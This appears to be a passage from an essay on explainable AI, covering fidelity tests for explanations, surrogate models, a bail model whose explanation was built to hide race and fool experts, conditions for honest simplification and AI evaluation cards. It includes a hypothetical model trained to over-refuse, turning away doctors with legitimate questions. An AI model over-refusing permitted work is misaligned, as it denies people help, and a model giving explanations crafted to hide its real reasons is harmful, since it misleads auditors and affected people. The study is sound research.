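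Sullivan asks whether the methods succeed, and suggests three tests of whether an explanation distorts only what makes no difference. The lender's sentence, "It approves incomes above 30,000", shows how the tests differ.

| Test | What it requires | Result for the lender's sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Map | The explanation and the model give the same output for every input | Fails, because it is wrong about 50 of 1,000 applicants |
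| Elimination | Removing the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant leaves this decision unchanged | Passes for a 40-year-old earning 45,000, fails for a 23-year-old earning the same |
| Probability | One of the other tests succeeds with a probability above a chosen threshold | Passes the map test at a threshold of 90%, fails it at 99% |

An engineer looking for bugs may be content with an explanation that is usually right, but an applicant wants the reason for the decision in her case. Sullivan concludes that LIME and SHAP probably distort more than they should, citing a study in which even the best explanation method fell just short of 85% agreement with the model. She knew of no experiment that applied the elimination test, although testers come close when they remove low-ranked features and watch the output.

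An explanation can pass the elimination test and still be bad advice. "Your income is too low" passes the test for a 22-year-old who earns 20,000, because the lender's model would reject him on that income at any age. But if he finds a job that pays 35,000, the model will reject him again for being under 25. Sullivan therefore separates explanations of a decision from advice on how to reverse it, and thinks people should know which they are getting.

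### Tools for experts and answers for applicants

*Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) compares surrogate models to Newtonian physics, which is good enough for most engineering but breaks down at very large and very small scales. Experts can use it safely because they know where it breaks down. Someone refused a loan doesn't know this about a surrogate, so it may mislead her if the lender presents it as an explanation.

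A person may believe that a creature is a bee because it has six legs and four wings. If she hears that it has three wings, she will assume it has lost one. If it has two, she may decide that it is a fly, but she will call it a spider only if it has eight legs and no wings. A surrogate that gives one fixed weight to legs and another to wings can't describe this reasoning, because the importance of a wing depends on how many are missing and on the number of legs.

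Mittelstadt and colleagues prefer to give people a contrast, such as "with another 3,000 a year, you would have got the loan". A program can calculate this exactly from the model, so no approximation is needed. They concede that a contrast is of little use if the applicant isn't interested in the change it describes. They also warn that whoever chooses the explanation may choose one that discourages her from disputing the decision.

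Páez draws the opposite conclusion from the comparison with scientific models. He thinks a good surrogate can give people a general grasp of how a model works, which a few contrasts can't. An applicant who knows only that another 3,000 would have been enough can't tell whether it would still be enough if she also moved house. But Páez requires a surrogate to be as faithful as possible and "absolutely transparent" about its limitations. Both sides think a surrogate can mislead people who don't know its limits, and they seem to differ mainly over how often ordinary readers can learn those limits.

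Fleisher also sets a stricter standard when a decision deprives somebody of a loan, a job or her freedom. If a lender tells an applicant that her income was too low, that must be the real reason for the decision. Otherwise the lender has failed to respect her right to an explanation.

Scientists who hope to learn about the world from a model face a different limit. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) accept that a faithful explanation can show what a model relies on, but deny that it can show, on its own, how the thing the model predicts works. Accuracy tests compare the model's predictions with outcomes, and fidelity tests compare the explanation with the model. Neither test examines what causes the outcomes, so better scores on both would still provide no information about those causes.

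The asthma graph in Weld's pneumonia model was completely faithful to the model, but a reader could have concluded from it that asthma protects people. Oh and Jin hold that an explanation like this can suggest at most a possible cause, and that even this suggestion needs outside support, such as an experiment or an established theory.

### A bail model with race left out

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested whether an explanation with high fidelity could make experts trust a model they would otherwise reject. They built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender. The model consisted of readable rules, so they could also show people the model itself and ask whether they trusted it. They then altered a program that searches for short, faithful sets of rules so that it could not mention race or gender and favoured features that people expected to see, such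 as earlier failures to appear in court.

Specialists in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times as likely to trust the model if they saw this explanation instead of the model's own rules.

A fidelity score would not necessarily have warned them. Suppose the best unrestricted explanation disagrees with the model in a share *L* of cases. Suppose also that the best stand-in model without race disagrees with the original in a share *r*, and that keeping race out of the explanation of that stand-in adds an error of *a*. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that there is then an explanation without race that disagrees with the original model in at most

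*L* + 2*r* + *a*

of cases. The *r* counts twice because the argument goes from the original model to the stand-in and back again. If *L* is 3%, *r* is 2% and *a* is 1%, the total is 8%. Somebody who trusts any sensible-looking explanation with a fidelity of 92% could therefore accept one that hides race. The value of *r* is small whenever other features, such as a person's address, nearly reveal her race.

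They also prove that a misleading explanation can have perfect fidelity. This could happen with the lender whose applicants under 25 were exactly those with short credit histories.

Lakkaraju and Bastani set out to mislead people, so their result doesn't show how often ordinary explanations mislead. But a company that picked whichever explanation its customers liked best could end up with a similarly misleading one without meaning to deceive anybody.

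Users may find even faithful explanations opaque or arbitrary, according to *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of explanations for a system that identifies fake reviews. The paper calls this effect a "transparency gloss" and warns that it can give people a false sense of understanding.

### Four conditions and some hard cases

These cases suggest four conditions for an honest simplification:

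1. Nothing the writer left out or changed would alter the reader's decision.
2. The writer marks where the account departs from the truth.
3. The writer says which cases the account covers.
4. Somebody can check the account against the model.

The lender's sentence is right for 95% of applicants. It meets the first condition for a 40-year-old but fails it for a 23-year-old who earns 45,000 and is deciding whether to apply. The writer therefore has to check the sentence for each group of readers, because the overall figure doesn't show which groups it is wrong for. Adding the age rule is easy to justify here. If the rule takes three seconds to read, 1,000 applicants spend a total of 50 minutes on it. If it spares 50 young people an hour each on hopeless applications, it saves 50 hours. The choice is harder when a model has hundreds of exceptions that each affect only a few people.

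Readers also use an explanation to decide whether to object to the model's decision. Suppose a model lowers women's scores but would approve a particular woman if she earned another 5,000. The advice to earn another 5,000 is sound, and knowing about the penalty might not change what she does about her salary, but it might well lead her to complain.

*Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) suggests giving up completeness rather than fidelity when simplifying an explanation. One AI expert interviewed for it warned that a false explanation could be especially dangerous in critical medical uses. This is a sensible default, since readers are more likely to notice a gap than a falsehood. But the advice to earn another 5,000 leaves out what the woman most needs to know, even though it is true.

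A general warning that an account is simplified hardly meets the second condition. Readers of the bail explanation would learn nothing about race from the warning "This summary approximates the model". A useful warning specifies what is missing or false, for example "this leaves out a separate rule for people under 25". Sometimes the writer doesn't know, because nobody can list every way in which a surrogate departs from a large network. The writer can then report a measured rate of disagreement between the two, preferably for several groups of people.

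*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) applies Elgin's idea to safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. It distinguishes felicitous falsehoods, which are deliberately inaccurate to make something easier to see, from useful assumptions, which people accept for the sake of the argument. "Attackers will have no more than a month" might be a useful assumption, and a reviewer can ask for evidence that it is true. "Each safeguard fails independently" might be a felicitous falsehood. If everybody already knows that the safeguards aren't fully independent, the reviewer has to ask whether the simplification hides a danger, such as a power cut that disables all of them at once.

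Stating the range where a simplification holds can be as simple as adding "if you are 25 or over" to the lender's sentence, which makes it exactly right. But for a surrogate like LIME's, the range is a set of inputs "close" to one case, and few applicants could tell whether that set includes a friend who is two years older and has half the debt.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proposes an informal conjecture that a model with useful local explanations for every case must already be simple, which would make this a general problem. Whether the conjecture holds depends heavily on what counts as useful. But if something like it is true, an honest lender with a complex model will sometimes have to tell an applicant that no short explanation is reliable in her case.

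Whether an account meets the fourth condition depends on what the checker tests. The misleading bail explanation could do very well on a test that only compared its outputs with the model's. To find out whether race plays a part, a checker would have to change a defendant's recorded race, keep everything else the same, and see whether the decision changed. Even this test wouldn't catch a model that used address as a substitute for race. A defendant usually can't run either test, so the condition is worth little unless an outside body with access to the model runs them. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* cites work by Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg showing that auditing explanations afterwards is hard.

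A writer can meet all four conditions in every sentence and still choose the sentences for their effect on the reader. Sullivan warns of "explanation hacking", using the flexibility of explanation methods to show people only what they will find agreeable. A company could guard against this by committing to a method before it sees any explanations, much as the tax office in Kroll and colleagues' example commits to its audit rule in advance.

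### Reasons the public can follow

The four conditions take for granted that explaining a decision doesn't change it. In *Transparency is Surveillance*, Nguyen argues that it often does. He starts from the philosopher Onora O'Neill's argument, in her 2002 lectures on trust, that people who know the public will read their words may hide their real reasons behind evasions or half-truths. Nguyen thinks the effect can go further. Experts often have reasons that only other experts can follow, so if they have to justify themselves to everyone, they may stop doing things they can't justify in simple terms, even when those things are right.

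One of his examples is Charity Navigator, which rates charities for donors. For much of its existence, it relied mainly on how little a charity spent on its own staff and administration. The measure seemed good at first glance, and many donors used it. Charities competed for better ratings by cutting these costs, and some ended up with too few workers to function effectively.

If newspapers always quoted an AI model's refusal rate on dangerous questions, its developer might train it to refuse more often. The model might then turn away doctors with legitimate questions, even if the developer's own experts would have preferred one that judged each request more carefully.

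Nguyen chose cases where the effect is most pronounced, mostly involving simple public metrics, so they don't show that every plain explanation distorts expert work this badly. He also thinks transparency is necessary where people have good reason to distrust those in charge, and a company that profits from its model gives them some reason. He thinks trust and transparency both have drawbacks, and people have to find a compromise in each case. One option is to show the detailed reasoning to other experts instead of the public, which he expects would reduce the distortion but not remove it.

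### Short claims that link to their evidence

A layered document puts a short claim on top for most readers and the evidence underneath for those who want to check it. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a large interactive version they built for AI test results. It covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks (standard tests) and 101,843 results, and has separate Research and Policy views.

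In one example, a reader sees that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on the MATH benchmark. She follows the claim down through five levels and learns that the figure is the model's accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500, one version of the benchmark, as reported in a collection called Artificial Analysis. The cards also flag missing test settings and incomplete documentation, and show who reported a score and whether it is comparable with others.

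The same database shows how little there often is to link to.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Results that lack at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test | 96.5% |
| Median completeness of the documentation for a benchmark | 10.7% |
| Pairs of model and benchmark with results from only one party | 98.2% |
| Groups of results from several organisations in which scores diverge by more than a 5% threshold | 51.9% |

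A reader who traces a claim back to its evidence will usually find a number from a single source, without all the details needed to repeat the test. Developers' own reports gave the least detail. Where Reuel and colleagues could pair a developer's report with an outsider's, the developers had reported 0.0% of the basic settings and the outsiders 16.6%. The developers may well have the settings in their own files, but readers can't see them.

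The figures on disagreement are a good argument for outside checks. Only about 18 in every 1,000 pairs of model and benchmark have results from more than one party, and those results often diverge. The organisations may have used different settings, so the divergence needn't mean that anyone made a mistake. Still, a summary based on one report could change noticeably if someone else ran the test.

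Outsiders can also check a summary without running tests. Officials at the EU's AI Office, who receive full safety reports while the public gets at most a summary, could compare the two. Comparing OpenAI's launch post with its system card would show that "most aligned in the world" goes beyond the published results, but it would not reveal a result that OpenAI had left out of both.

### Readers who stop at the top

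Reuel and colleagues interviewed evaluators, engineers and policy staff about which details they needed before they could use a result and which were merely helpful. The interviews suggest that such readers want more than a headline score, but people don't always read what they ask for. Studies of privacy policies cited by Nissenbaum found that people generally don't read the full text. Visitors to a website may gain little from reading it, but a hospital that chooses a model from a summary could lose a great deal.

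Layering can work even if only a few capable people read the detailed evidence, provided that other readers hear what they found. For example, Zvi Mowshowitz read Google's 217-page report on Gemini 4 Argon and wrote about what was missing, so his readers learned of the gaps without opening it.

Layering an explanation cannot help much if the top layer gives readers no reason to look further. OpenAI's safety overview for Astra, for example, links to the full card but doesn't mention that the serious flags depended on the models' written reasoning. A separate link for each claim might not help either, because readers would still have to connect the fall in flags with the change in what Astra writes down.

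The 23-year-old applicant is in a similar position, because "It approves incomes above 30,000" seems complete and gives her no reason to open the full rules. The top layer has to include a warning that she may be an exception, and "different rules apply if you are under 25" would be enough.
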